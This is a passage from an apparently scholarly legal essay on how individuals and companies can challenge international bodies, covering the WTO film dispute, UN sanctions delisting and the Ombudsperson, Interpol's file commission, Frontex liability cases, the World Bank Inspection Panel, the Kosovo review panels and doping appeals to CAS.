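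The WTO panel rejected the American claims in 1998 because the United States had not shown that the Japanese measures upset the competitive position it could expect from earlier tariff agreements or discriminated against imported film. The United States did not appeal, and Kodak could not appeal by itself. If the United States had won, Japan would have had to change its measures, but Kodak would have had no right to compensation. Fuji was not a party either, although its conduct was central to the dispute.

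Kodak was a large company with a sympathetic government and a formal way to petition it. Exporters without those advantages depend on their government's goodwill, as companies seeking diplomatic protection do, but they do not have to exhaust local remedies first.

### Inspected chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to commercial plants that make or use certain chemicals. An inspection can interrupt production and expose trade secrets, but the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the company almost entirely through its government. The government declares the plant, accompanies the inspectors and negotiates any agreement on how they inspect it. It also receives the inspectors' findings and may comment on their report.

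A company that thinks inspectors have exceeded their authority can object during the inspection through the government's representatives, but it cannot bring a case against the OPCW under the convention. If an inspector leaks a secret formula, a special commission can consider the breach as a dispute between the state and the OPCW. The convention exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, although its Director-General may waive a staff member's immunity in serious cases.

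National law can partly fill this gap. A 1998 US act requires the government to get a warrant to inspect a plant if the owner refuses consent. It also allows claims for damages against the United States for wrongs committed by OPCW inspectors. A company can therefore sue at home, and the government is liable for inspectors it does not employ. This remedy depends on each state passing such a law, and a damages award does not oblige the OPCW to change how it inspects.

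### Do firms get better access than injured people?

Individuals bring far more cases than companies do. Investors had brought more than 1,300 known treaty arbitrations by the end of 2023, over almost four decades. The European Court of Human Rights took on more than twenty times as many applications in 2025 alone, a minority of them from companies. However, investors can usually skip the local courts and help choose the tribunal, while human rights applicants can do neither. Individuals can also use investment treaties, but only if they have invested abroad.

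The contrast is sharper at the Seabed Disputes Chamber, where mining companies brought both cases against the Authority, and the islanders and fishing communities whom mining might harm have no right to bring one. Greenpeace International's *Corporate Capture of the Deep Sea* (2026) accuses The Metals Company of suing the Authority for "just performing a regulatory investigation". The company replies that contractors who have spent hundreds of millions of dollars should know the basis of an inquiry and have a meaningful chance to respond.

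The company's reply is convincing within its scope. An enforcer acts directly against the contractor, may end its contract, and holds information that the contractor needs to defend itself. Anyone in that position should have a hearing, whatever one thinks of seabed mining. Under *Plaumann*, courts also do not favour firms merely for being firms. The clementine importer and the tobacco companies failed the same test as the climate applicants.

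This justifies giving contractors access, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone else. An islander whose fishing grounds are damaged because the Authority failed to act bears the consequences as directly as a contractor it treats severely. National courts can sometimes hear complaints about both leniency and severity. In August 2026 groups from American Samoa and Hawaiʻi sued the US fisheries agency over its approval of a planned sale of mining leases in American waters, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). A judge threw out the approval in November, but the auction was still scheduled when The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (2026) reported the ruling.

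For mining in the Area, similar groups would have to find a state willing to sue the Authority for being too lenient. Article 187 has allowed such a case since 1994, but no state has brought one. The Authority therefore has more reason to expect a lawsuit when it investigates a contractor than when it does not.

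## People and firms on UN sanctions lists

The treaty that set up the International Seabed Authority lets seabed contractors sue it, but no treaty gives people on the UN Security Council's sanctions lists a similar right against the Council. For years, only a government could ask for a name to be removed. The Council changed this in stages between 2006 and 2011, but much more for one list than for the others. People and firms on that list, which covers al-Qaida and Islamic State, can now apply directly to an Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines each case and recommends whether to remove the name.

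### Removal at a government's request

The list began with resolution 1267 of October 1999, in which the Council ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's funds because the Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden. A committee of all fifteen Council members runs the list. The Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates in December 2000, and the committee added names quickly after the attacks of September 2001. A government proposed a name, and unless another member objected within a few days, every state had to freeze that person's assets. From January 2002 states also had to stop listed people at their borders. People usually found out they had been listed afterwards, with little or no explanation.

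The committee first adopted a procedure for removing names in November 2002. A listed person could ask the government of his country of residence or nationality to take up his case. That government was supposed to consult the one that had proposed listing him. It could then send a request to the committee, where any member could block it. In some ways this was more generous than diplomatic protection, because the country of residence could act and the person did not have to exhaust local remedies first. But governments could still refuse to take up a case.

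The UN sanctions committee listed three Swedes of Somali origin in November 2001 for alleged links to Al Barakaat, a money-transfer network. Fortunately for them, Sweden lobbied for their removal, and two came off the list in August 2002. The third stayed on it until 2006, even with his government's support.

Concern about the lack of redress predated the al-Qaida list. It grew as UN sanctions regimes multiplied in the 1990s, according to *Sanctions* (2024), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Security Council. In December 2006 the Council responded with resolution 1730, which created the Focal Point for De-listing, an office in the UN Secretariat where listed people and firms could apply directly to be removed.

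Complainants could now file requests with the Focal Point themselves, but they still needed a government's support. The Focal Point forwarded each request to the government that had proposed the name and to the governments of the complainant's countries of nationality and residence. If one of them supported removal, the request went on the committee's agenda. If none did, and no other committee member took it up, the request failed. The Focal Point did not assess the evidence or recommend an outcome.

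### Suing whoever carried out the listing

No court had jurisdiction over the Security Council, so listed people sued the governments and EU institutions that carried out its decisions.

Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a Belgian couple, brought a complaint against Belgium. They ran the European branch of an American charity that the sanctions committee had listed. Belgium gave the committee their names in November 2002, soon after opening a criminal investigation, and the committee listed them in January 2003. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered the government to ask for their removal. The government asked, but the committee did not agree, even after the criminal case collapsed that December.

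The couple took their case to the UN Human Rights Committee. In *Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium* (2008), the Human Rights Committee accepted that Belgium could not remove their names from the UN sanctions list by itself, but found that it had violated their freedom of movement and unlawfully attacked their honour and reputation, partly because it had put their names forward before the investigation was finished. It told Belgium to do everything it could to get the names removed, and the sanctions committee removed them in July 2009. The complaint against Belgium therefore helped to change a UN list, but Belgium had proposed the names itself and by then wanted them removed.

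Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, sued the Council of the EU and the European Commission. The UN sanctions committee had listed him in October 2001, and the EU had then named him in its own regulation freezing assets, so he met the *Plaumann* test for individual concern. He lost at first instance in 2005, when the judges ruled that they could review the freeze only against the few rules of international law from which no state may depart.

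In September 2008 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when it carried out UN sanctions. The EU had never told Kadi why it had frozen his money or given him a chance to reply. The judges accepted that a warning would have let him move the money, but said he should have received the reasons afterwards. They annulled the regulation as it applied to him but left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

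The Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi for comment and listed him again in November 2008. This time he sued the Commission. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him again, holding that EU judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficient factual basis. The Commission had only the summary and could not produce evidence to support it. When a listed person sues the body that carries out a measure because she cannot sue the one that decided on it, the body she sues may not know why she was listed.

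Youssef Nada was one of two complainants who sued Switzerland at the European Court of Human Rights. He was an elderly businessman with Italian and Egyptian nationality who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. The UN sanctions committee listed him in November 2001. Switzerland later barred him from crossing its territory, so he could not leave the enclave without a special exemption, even to see his doctors. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in May 2005 without substantiating the accusations, but Switzerland did not tell the committee this until September 2009. The committee took his name off the list later that month.

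In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Nada's right to respect for private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. Switzerland had argued that the UN Security Council's sanctions resolutions left it no choice. The judges found that it had some freedom in how it applied them and had not done enough to take account of his situation.

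The second case, *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), concerned a different list, kept by a UN committee dealing with Iraqi assets. According to the Security Council, Khalaf Al-Dulimi had handled finances for Saddam Hussein's secret services. The committee listed him and his Panamanian company in 2004, and Switzerland moved to confiscate their money and transfer it to a development fund for Iraq. The Swiss courts checked that the names were on the list but refused to review whether the listings were justified.

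The Grand Chamber held, by fifteen votes to two, that Switzerland had denied Al-Dulimi and the company access to a court. The Security Council had not expressly excluded judicial review, so the Swiss judges should at least have checked that the listing was not arbitrary. Judge Nussberger, who dissented, thought that the resolution left Switzerland no room for such a check. Her reading is arguably closer to what the Council intended in 2003, when it ordered states to transfer the assets without delay. The practical advantage of the majority's approach is that a state can respect both the UN Charter and human rights law unless the Council expressly tells it to ignore human rights law.

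Critics of these judgments feared that states would apply sanctions unevenly if each court could decide which listings to accept. The concern is valid, because money unfrozen in one country can move to another, and Article 103 of the Charter exists to prevent states from choosing which Council decisions to follow. But the courts stepped in because the Council offered no serious review of its own. The complainants also got only limited relief. Kadi's victory in 2008 did not bind Saudi Arabia, the United States or the UN committee, and he stayed on the UN list for another four years.

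### The Ombudsperson's recommendation

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in resolution 1904 of December 2009, fifteen months after the first *Kadi* judgment. It did not say that the courts had compelled it to act, but the preamble to its later resolution *S/RES/2253 (2015)* refers to "the challenges, both legal and otherwise" that states faced over the sanctions. European governments have been more direct. *Joint Statement* (2025), which the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations made on behalf of eleven states, warned that national authorities may be legally unable to carry out UN sanctions fully if courts find the procedures inadequate.

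Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became the first Ombudsperson in 2010. She could gather information and set out the main arguments, but the committee still needed consensus to remove a name. Under resolution 1989, which the Security Council adopted in June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep them or a member has the question sent to the Council. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list, though a committee member can still propose removal under the ordinary consensus rule.

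The 2011 rule is weaker on paper than it first appears, because one dissatisfied member can send a case to the Council. The sanctions then continue until the Council votes, and a permanent member could presumably use its veto to keep them. In practice, according to a United Nations page from May 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation. Kadi also applied to the Ombudsperson. His name came off the UN list in October 2012, nine months before his second victory in Luxembourg, and the removal applied in every country.

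### An application from start to finish

Any person or entity on the list may apply. The United Nations' *For Future Petitioners* explains that an applicant does not need a lawyer or a set form and may write in any language, although one of the UN's six official languages is preferable. Relatives and lawyers can help. In one recent case, the Ombudsperson could not safely contact the complainant and instead spoke to the family member and lawyer who had filed for him. Governments cannot take over the application. Richard Malanjum (2024), then the Ombudsperson, stressed in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* that the listed person must take the necessary steps. Someone who applies again after a refusal must provide additional information, or the office returns the request.

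The first phase, information gathering, lasts four months, and the Ombudsperson can extend it by two. The Ombudsperson sends the application to the committee and asks for information from relevant governments, including the one that proposed the name and those of the applicant's countries of nationality and residence. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one made for a single case. Governments do not have to answer, and seven states did not reply in the two cases that ended between April and September 2024. The committee's team of sanctions experts also contributes, but Malanjum described its information in the four cases then open as "not extensive".

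The dialogue phase comes next and lasts two months, but it can run for two more. The Ombudsperson questions the complainant and normally travels to interview him in person, because this makes it easier to judge his credibility and state of mind. The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report with a recommendation.

The question in that report is whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list. Malanjum explained that he considered only the information gathered during the review and made no assumptions about what the committee had seen when it first listed someone. National court judgments could be relevant but did not bind him. The process is therefore not an appeal against the original listing. A man who left al-Qaida ten years ago can succeed, and so can a man who never belonged to it. But the man who never belonged does not get a ruling that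 the UN was wrong to freeze his money.

The report goes to the committee and, under rules the Council adopted in June 2024, also to the governments that supplied information. These governments may attend when the Ombudsperson presents the report, but they leave before the committee discusses it. Afterwards complainants receive a redacted copy, whether they have won or lost. Previously they received only a summary. The dates of five recent cases come from the two reports in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum and Malanjum, 2025).

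| Case | Sent to the committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Refused, 5 July 2024 |
| 107, Yassine Chekkouri | 23 June 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 21 June 2024 | Removed, 23 August 2024 |
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Refused, 7 October 2024 |
| 109, Lionel Dumont | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | Removed, 21 February 2025 |
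| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Refused, 7 March 2025 |

Each case took between twelve and fourteen months. The committee refused the three unsuccessful applications on the day it heard the report, while the two successful complainants waited about two more months because of the 60-day rule. This is faster than most international litigation, but complainants must live for a year or more on the money a government allows for basic expenses.

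### Seventy-two removals

Malanjum reported that the office had accepted 112 applications by 28 March 2025. Individuals filed 104 alone, entities filed six alone, and the other two were joint applications by an individual and one or more entities. Complainants had a lawyer in 64 cases. The committee had decided 105 cases after the full process, granting 72 applications and refusing 33. Four more people came off the list before the process ended, one complainant withdrew, and two cases were still open.

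The 72 successful applications removed 67 people and 28 entities from the list, as well as one entity that was already listed under another name. One application can evidently cover several firms, so the small number filed by entities understates how much companies have benefited.

The committee removed another name on 9 June 2025 after an application to the Ombudsperson, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). This was almost certainly case 110, the only one awaiting the committee's decision in March. The removal would bring the total to 73 in 106 decided cases.

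Almost 70% of applications succeed, a far higher rate than in Strasbourg. Those who apply are probably the ones with the best chance, and an active fighter is unlikely to invite an interview, so the rate does not show that 70% of the people on the list should come off. The Ombudsperson considers only whether a person should be listed now, so a successful application does not prove that the original listing was wrong.

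The figures are even less informative about people who never apply. The list held roughly 250 people and 90 groups and firms in the mid-2020s, but the office accepted only one new application in the year to 28 March 2025. Malanjum suggested that the number might be low partly because listed people don't know about the process. In 2025 he added that their governments often did not know about it either, and he raised the problem with several states in South-East Asia. A right to apply is of little use to people who haven't been told that they are on a list or how to get off it. Others may know about the office but not want to deal with it, and some may be dead.

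The committee also reviews names itself, though sometimes very late. On 21 May 2026 it removed seven entries, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). They included entries for Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaida courier who had reportedly died in a drone strike in October 2012, and for a man born in 1930.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the refusals, because the Ombudsperson's office never names unsuccessful applicants and keeps its reports confidential. Malanjum favoured publishing redacted reports on people taken off the list, but he worried that governments would share less if they expected their information to become public. For now, applicants cannot consult published decisions to learn what persuaded the Ombudsperson in earlier cases.

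### Resignation and a shortage of money

On 4 March 2025 Malanjum gave notice that he would leave on 1 October. He did not explain why in his report that month, but he wrote that the UN was short of cash and that the Secretariat had told him it could not pay for his trip in one case. He had to cancel meetings with officials and interviews with the complainant and a character witness. The committee allowed an exceptional two-month extension, the complainant agreed, and Malanjum made the trip once money became available. He did not think the delay had made the procedure unfair, but he warned against treating it as a precedent.

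Translation also took longer, which delayed the decision to accept applications and the committee's discussion of his reports. Malanjum worked under a consultant's contract, and the UN could not guarantee funds for longer periods. In 2024 he had already written that the office lacked full autonomy from the Secretariat. A complainant could reasonably worry that the organisation he is challenging controls the Ombudsperson's pay and travel, even if the Ombudsperson is entirely impartial.

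Malanjum gave almost seven months' notice so that the UN could recruit a successor without leaving a gap. He told the complainant in case 112, whose application had only just begun, that somebody else might take it over. During an earlier vacancy, a legal officer had to send the office's update for August 2017 to February 2018 (reproduced in United Nations, *Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2018). The Secretary-General did not announce a new Ombudsperson, Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, until May 2018 (Guterres, *Letter dated 24 May 2018 from the Secretary-General*, 2018). The office has no deputy who could take over, and Malanjum was concerned about who would protect the staff's independence between appointments.

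The office's mandate is also temporary and will end on 17 June 2027 unless the Security Council renews it, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). Complainants' access therefore depends on the consent of the Council, whose measures they are contesting. Seabed contractors have more secure access, because the Authority cannot change its treaty by itself.

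### People on the other lists

The Ombudsperson cannot help anyone on the UN's other lists, such as those for Libya, North Korea, Haiti and the Taliban, who have had a separate list since June 2011. People on these lists have to use the Focal Point instead. For the al-Qaida list, according to the United Nations, the Focal Point handles only requests for exemptions from the freeze or travel ban, communications from people who have already come off the list, and complaints from people who say they have been mistaken for a listed person.

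In July 2024 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2744, drafted by Malta and the United States, to strengthen the Focal Point. The Focal Point, which used to only forward letters, is now to gather information, talk to the complainant and report to the relevant committee. This brings the procedure closer to the Ombudsperson's. But the resolution does not extend the 2011 rule to the other lists, so their committees still decide by consensus and a single member can keep someone on a list.

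One defence of the difference is that some of these lists are meant to push armed groups or governments towards a settlement, and Council members may want to remove a name in return for a concession. An independent official who judged each case on its evidence would make such bargains harder. This is a better reason for keeping a warlord on a list during negotiations than for keeping a businessman who has no part in them. The freeze is as severe for the businessman as for someone on the al-Qaida list, and *Al-Dulimi* shows that courts may object to it just as much.

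The improved procedure was also slow to start. The Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint the new Focal Point within three months, but the United Nations (2025) was still advertising the post in March and April 2025. On 22 December 2025 the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations complained that it was still empty. The eleven governments welcomed an agreement on guidelines for the work and urged the Council to agree on a candidate.

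The draft that the UN Security Council (2024) put to the vote replaced the 2006 procedure with a new one for every application filed from the date of adoption. But the United Nations told applicants that it would begin to apply the new procedure only after the appointment. The delay therefore left anyone who applied between adoption and the appointment without a procedure to use in the meantime.

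A disagreement over committee chairs has added to the problem. The chairs manage requests for removal, and in March 2025 Malanjum was waiting for the Council to name one for the al-Qaida committee. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reported that another prolonged delay in allocating the posts had strained the committees' work.

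## Complaint bodies built into enforcement agencies

Interpol, the EU border agency Frontex and the World Bank each have their own complaint procedure, as the Security Council does, and the UN and EU missions in Kosovo each set up a panel. These bodies hear people whom few courts would hear, and nobody needs a government's support to file. But the agency under review usually appoints the members, pays for the staff and can rewrite the rules. In international sport, by contrast, several parties can appeal doping cases to a tribunal outside the agencies that enforce the rules.

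### Wanted notices and Interpol's files

Interpol connects the police forces of 196 countries. At a country's request, it publishes red notices, asking police elsewhere to find a wanted person and hold them until the country seeks their extradition. Countries can also send one another similar alerts, called diffusions, through Interpol's network. Interpol does not arrest anyone, but a notice can lead to someone losing their liberty or bank account. Some governments have used notices against political opponents.

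A person who suspects that she is in Interpol's files can ask the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF) what data Interpol holds about her, or request their correction or deletion. Companies can also apply if the data concern them. Interpol requires the request to come from the person concerned or her authorised representative, so a campaign group cannot act for an exiled journalist without his permission. A parent can apply for a child with a document proving the relationship, according to Interpol's *Admissibility of a request to the CCF*. Applicants do not need a lawyer or proof that a notice exists, which would often be impossible to get because Interpol does not publish most red notices.

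The Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files asks Interpol's permanent staff, the General Secretariat, whether they hold data on the applicant. If they do, it hears from both the applicant and the national police bureau that supplied the data. It should decide access requests within four months and deletion requests within nine. McHenry and Kamara (2025) stressed in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* that the only question is whether the data comply with Interpol's rules. The Commission cannot decide whether an applicant is guilty, whether the police fabricated evidence, or whether a country's courts are generally fair. Under its statute, its decisions on requests bind Interpol, which must delete the data if the applicant wins, but the country's own arrest warrant remains in force.

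The Commission's predecessor considered five requests at its 1986 session, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026). The Commission received 975 admissible requests in 2017. In 2024 it received 2,586 requests and closed 2,717, both records, as McHenry and Kamara reported. The Commission found that the data broke Interpol's rules in about 60% of the deletion cases it decided.

That success rate includes applicants who won because the national bureau never answered the Commission's questions. Members decide the harder cases together at their sessions, where they found 65% of the data compliant, so most of those applicants lost. The overall share of compliant data rose from 26% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Grossman Young & Hammond's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL’s CCF*. McHenry attributed the latest increases partly to more bureaus replying. As with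 the UN Ombudsperson, the figures cover only people who chose to apply.

Delay is the most obvious weakness. In some cases in 2024, the General Secretariat reportedly took up to six months just to say whether it held any data, longer than the period allowed for an access request. Interpol's member countries raised the Commission's budget from €2.5 million in 2024 to €4 million in 2025, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. McHenry still expected delays to get worse in 2025 and improve in 2026.

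### Changes to the Commission's statute

Interpol's member countries can also change the Commission's powers, and did so in November 2025. The General Secretariat must now answer the Commission's first question within 45 days, which clearly helps applicants. But if the Secretariat is still checking whether the data comply with the rules, the Commission must wait for it to finish, and that check has no firm deadline.

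*INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of someone jailed awaiting extradition because of an old red notice that Interpol has never fully reviewed, who needs the Commission to block the notice at once. Article 37 of the statute allows such provisional measures at any time, but the new rule might prevent the Commission from using them. Whether it does depends on how the Commission reads the two provisions together. The Commission could reasonably treat an urgent block as separate from its decision on the request.

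Another amendment lets the Commission dismiss a request for serious abuse of its proceedings and report suspected abuse to the General Secretariat, which can pass the matter to national police. Some applicants, representatives and police bureaus have submitted false documents to the Commission, but an applicant hiding from her own government may hesitate to file if her papers could reach the police.

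The Commission also has less power over messages that national bureaus send one another directly, which it can review only if someone reports a serious violation of Interpol's rules, according to Interpol's *About the CCF*. By 2021, the network carried more than 28 million free-text messages a year, as Bromund and colleagues note. A person named only in such messages may never find out, and so may be unable to report a violation.

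Governments also choose the Commission's members. Member countries nominate candidates, Interpol's Executive Committee checks their eligibility, and the General Assembly elects them. All seven seats came up for election at the assembly scheduled for 30 November to 3 December 2026 in Hong Kong. The winners included Padmini Singh, director of prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, who received 83 of 131 votes, according to DT Next's *India's Padmini Singh elected to key Interpol oversight panel*. Her employer is also India's national bureau for Interpol, the office whose data the Commission reviews when someone contests an Indian notice. Standing aside from Indian cases would remove the most obvious conflict, but not the wider worry that members owe their seats to the governments whose notices they review.

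### Complaints about Frontex

Frontex sends officers to help EU states guard their borders and coordinates flights that return migrants to other countries. A 2016 regulation set up its internal complaints procedure, which allowed any person "directly affected" by the actions of staff in a Frontex operation, or any party representing that person, to complain of a breach of fundamental rights. The 2019 regulation that replaced the 2016 one also covers failures to act.

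Frontex's fundamental rights officer, appointed by the agency's management board, decides whether a complaint is admissible. The officer sends complaints about Frontex's own staff to the executive director and complaints about national officers to their home state. The officer can recommend action but cannot order it or award compensation. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, reported in 2021 that Frontex had received 69 complaints through the procedure in about four years, 22 of them admissible. People who have just crossed a border without papers may not know about the procedure and may fear that a complaint will harm their asylum claim.

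Two Syrian Kurdish parents and their four children reached the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016 and said they wanted asylum. Eleven days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye, and they then fled to Iraq. They complained to Frontex in January 2017, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WS and Others v Frontex* (2025). Frontex's fundamental rights officer found the complaint admissible within six weeks but then waited for the Greek police to investigate. The police closed their investigation and refused to share their report because it was confidential. The officer issued his final report in October 2020, almost four years after the flight. The family objected that the report did not address what Frontex itself had done.

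They had also complained about Greece to the European Court of Human Rights. Greece settled that case for €75,000, or €12,500 for each of them, plus €1,500 in costs. In September 2021 they sued Frontex in the EU's General Court for about €136,000. The 2016 regulation allowed this because it made Frontex liable for damage caused by its staff and did not require anyone to use the internal procedure first. They had to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give individuals rights, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. They did not have to meet the *Plaumann* test, which applies to actions to annul an act and not to claims for damages.

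The General Court dismissed the claim in 2023, reasoning that Frontex had not caused the family's losses because Greece alone decided whom to return and Frontex gave only technical and operational support. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice set aside most of that judgment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025), Frontex must check that a written, enforceable return decision exists for everyone whom a state wants to put on a joint return flight. The judges also held that both Greece and Frontex could be liable for violations during the flight. In *Behrami*, by contrast, the Strasbourg court had treated the UN's responsibility as excluding that of the states. The Court of Justice sent the family's case back to the General Court, so after nine years it was still undecided whether Frontex owed them anything.

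The Court of Justice decided Alaa Hamoudi's appeal on the same day. Hamoudi, a Syrian, said he reached the Greek island of Samos in April 2020 and that Greek officers forced him back out to sea while a Frontex surveillance aircraft flew overhead. The General Court dismissed his claim because he had not proved that he was among the people pushed back. EU Law Analysis (2026) explains that his appeal concerned this requirement of actual damage, while the family's concerned causation.

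Hamoudi won his appeal, and his case also went back to the General Court. In *Alaa Hamoudi v European Border and Coast Guard Agency* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered, among other issues, prima facie evidence, meaning enough evidence to make a claim plausible at first sight, and the General Court's own duty to investigate. These issues matter a great deal to someone pushed out to sea, who is unlikely to have documents proving it. Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* welcomed the two rulings for rejecting the idea that Frontex merely carries out states' decisions, but neither ruling awarded any money.

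### Group requests to the World Bank

The World Bank lends to governments and does not enforce rules the way Interpol or Frontex does. But it attaches conditions to its loans, and the dams and roads it finances can displace people. Its executive directors, who represent the member states, created the Inspection Panel in 1993 after protests over the Sardar Sarovar dam in India.

The Panel accepts requests from groups of at least two people in the borrowing country who share a concern about a project. They must explain how the Bank's failure to follow its own policies has harmed them, or is likely to, and they must already have raised the problem with Bank staff. A local organisation can file for them, but a foreign one can do so only in exceptional cases, when the group has no suitable local representative and the executive directors agree. The group does not need a lawyer and can ask the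 Panel to keep its members' names confidential.

The group rule excludes few people, because most projects that displace one household displace its neighbours too. It also keeps out purely personal disputes. It works less well for someone harmed alone, such as a labourer who is the only person a project's guards have beaten. Even if her injury is worse than her neighbours' loss of farmland, she would need another affected person to join her complaint.

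The three members of the World Bank's Inspection Panel investigate the Bank, not the borrowing government. If the executive directors approve an investigation, the Panel reports its findings to them, the Bank's management proposes a response, and the directors decide what to do. The Panel cannot award compensation, and its findings are not binding, though they can have considerable influence. The first request, in 1994, concerned Arun III, a planned dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in August 1995.

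In its first thirty years, the Panel received more than 160 requests and investigated roughly a quarter of them, usually finding that the Bank had broken some of its own policies. A group may get what it wants through negotiation before an investigation starts, or may obtain a critical report and see little change in its village, so these numbers don't measure how often complainants succeed.

### Recommendations in Kosovo

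The UN mission in Kosovo, UNMIK, governed the territory from June 1999 and ran its police, courts and prisons. It had given itself immunity in Kosovo's courts, and after the *Behrami* decision in 2007, people could not take complaints against it to the European Court of Human Rights either. In March 2006 UNMIK created a Human Rights Advisory Panel. The head of the mission appointed its three members on the proposal of the European Court's president. Any person or group claiming to be the victim of a human rights violation by UNMIK could complain to the panel, directly or through a representative, after first trying any remedies that were available and effective.

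The Panel received 527 complaints before UNMIK stopped new filings in March 2010. Many came from relatives of people who had disappeared or died in 1999 and 2000. These relatives said that UNMIK's police had barely looked for the perpetrators. The Panel found violations in most of the cases it examined on the merits, but it could only recommend remedies, and UNMIK paid no compensation in response. Some complainants received an expression of regret. When the Panel closed in 2016, its members judged that the process had failed the people it was supposed to help.

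The most serious case concerned Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families whom UNMIK had housed in camps on land contaminated with lead. In 2008, 138 of them complained to the Panel. While the case was pending, UNMIK changed the rules to exclude complaints that could go through the UN's compensation claims process, so the Panel had to declare the families' complaint inadmissible in 2010. The UN rejected their compensation claims the following year, and the Panel reopened the case in 2012. In 2016 it found that UNMIK had violated their rights, and it recommended compensation. The UN Secretary-General expressed regret in 2017 and announced a voluntary trust fund for projects to help the affected communities, but no individual payments.

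EULEX, the EU's mission in Kosovo, took over much of the police and justice work there in December 2008. Its Human Rights Review Panel, created in 2009, accepted complaints from anyone except mission staff who claimed that EULEX had violated their rights while exercising its police and justice powers. The panel received about 200 complaints in its first decade, rejected most as inadmissible and found violations in a small minority. Its mandate expressly barred it from recommending financial compensation. Successful complainants received a finding in their favour and sometimes a promise that the mission would re-examine a file.

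Two relatives of people killed or abducted in Kosovo in 1999 sued the EU in Luxembourg after the panel closed their cases. The panel had found that EULEX breached their rights by failing to investigate properly, but EULEX had followed only some of its recommendations. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that the EU's courts could hear claims about a foreign and security mission if the act was not directly linked to a political or strategic choice. It sent part of the case back to the General Court. The UNMIK complainants had no comparable court.

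### Who may appeal a doping decision

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation that governments and the Olympic movement fund in equal shares. Its World Anti-Doping Code sets the rules that sports federations and national anti-doping agencies apply. A body applying the Code can ban an athlete for years, and nearly every sport in every country must respect the ban. Appeals go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne.

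For international-level athletes and international events, Article 13.2.3 of the Code's 2021 edition lets the following appeal directly to CAS:

- the athlete or other person whom the decision concerns;
- the other party to the case, usually the body that brought the charge;
- the international federation of the sport;
- the national anti-doping agency of the person's country of residence, or of a country where she is a national or licence holder;
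- the International Olympic Committee or International Paralympic Committee, if the decision could affect their Games;
- WADA.

Other athletes normally appeal to a national body first. WADA and the international federation can then take that body's decision to CAS.

The athlete may appeal because a wrong decision can end her career. The others on the list may appeal mainly because a decision can also be too lenient. A national agency may be reluctant to ban a popular champion from its own country, and if the agency and the champion are both satisfied, neither will appeal. The federation has to protect competitors in other countries and apply one standard throughout the sport. But it may have its own reasons to protect a star, so the Code gives WADA an independent right to appeal. WADA can skip a federation's internal appeal and go directly to CAS if no other party has appealed within that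 system.

The case of the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva shows why it matters who may appeal. She tested positive for a banned heart drug at 15, in a sample taken in December 2021. A Russian disciplinary committee found that she was not at fault and disqualified only her results from the day of the test. Russia's anti-doping agency, the International Skating Union and WADA all appealed, and in January 2024 CAS banned her for four years. The Russian decision would have stood if Valieva had been the only party allowed to appeal.

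Beaten competitors cannot appeal a doping decision to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). In 2021 China's anti-doping agency cleared 23 swimmers who had tested positive for the same drug, after concluding that their food had been contaminated. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and the international swimming federation decided not to appeal, and nobody else could, including swimmers who had raced against the 23 and the American anti-doping agency, which strongly criticised the decision. An investigator appointed by WADA later called its choice not to appeal reasonable.

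Awards by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) bind the World Anti-Doping Agency, the federations and the athlete, although the losing party can ask Switzerland's supreme court to set one aside on narrow grounds. CAS registers roughly 900 cases a year, a minority of them about doping. Sports authorities provide much of its funding, and athletes generally have to accept its jurisdiction to compete. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights still considered it sufficiently independent, with two of the seven judges dissenting.

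### Dependence and jurisdiction

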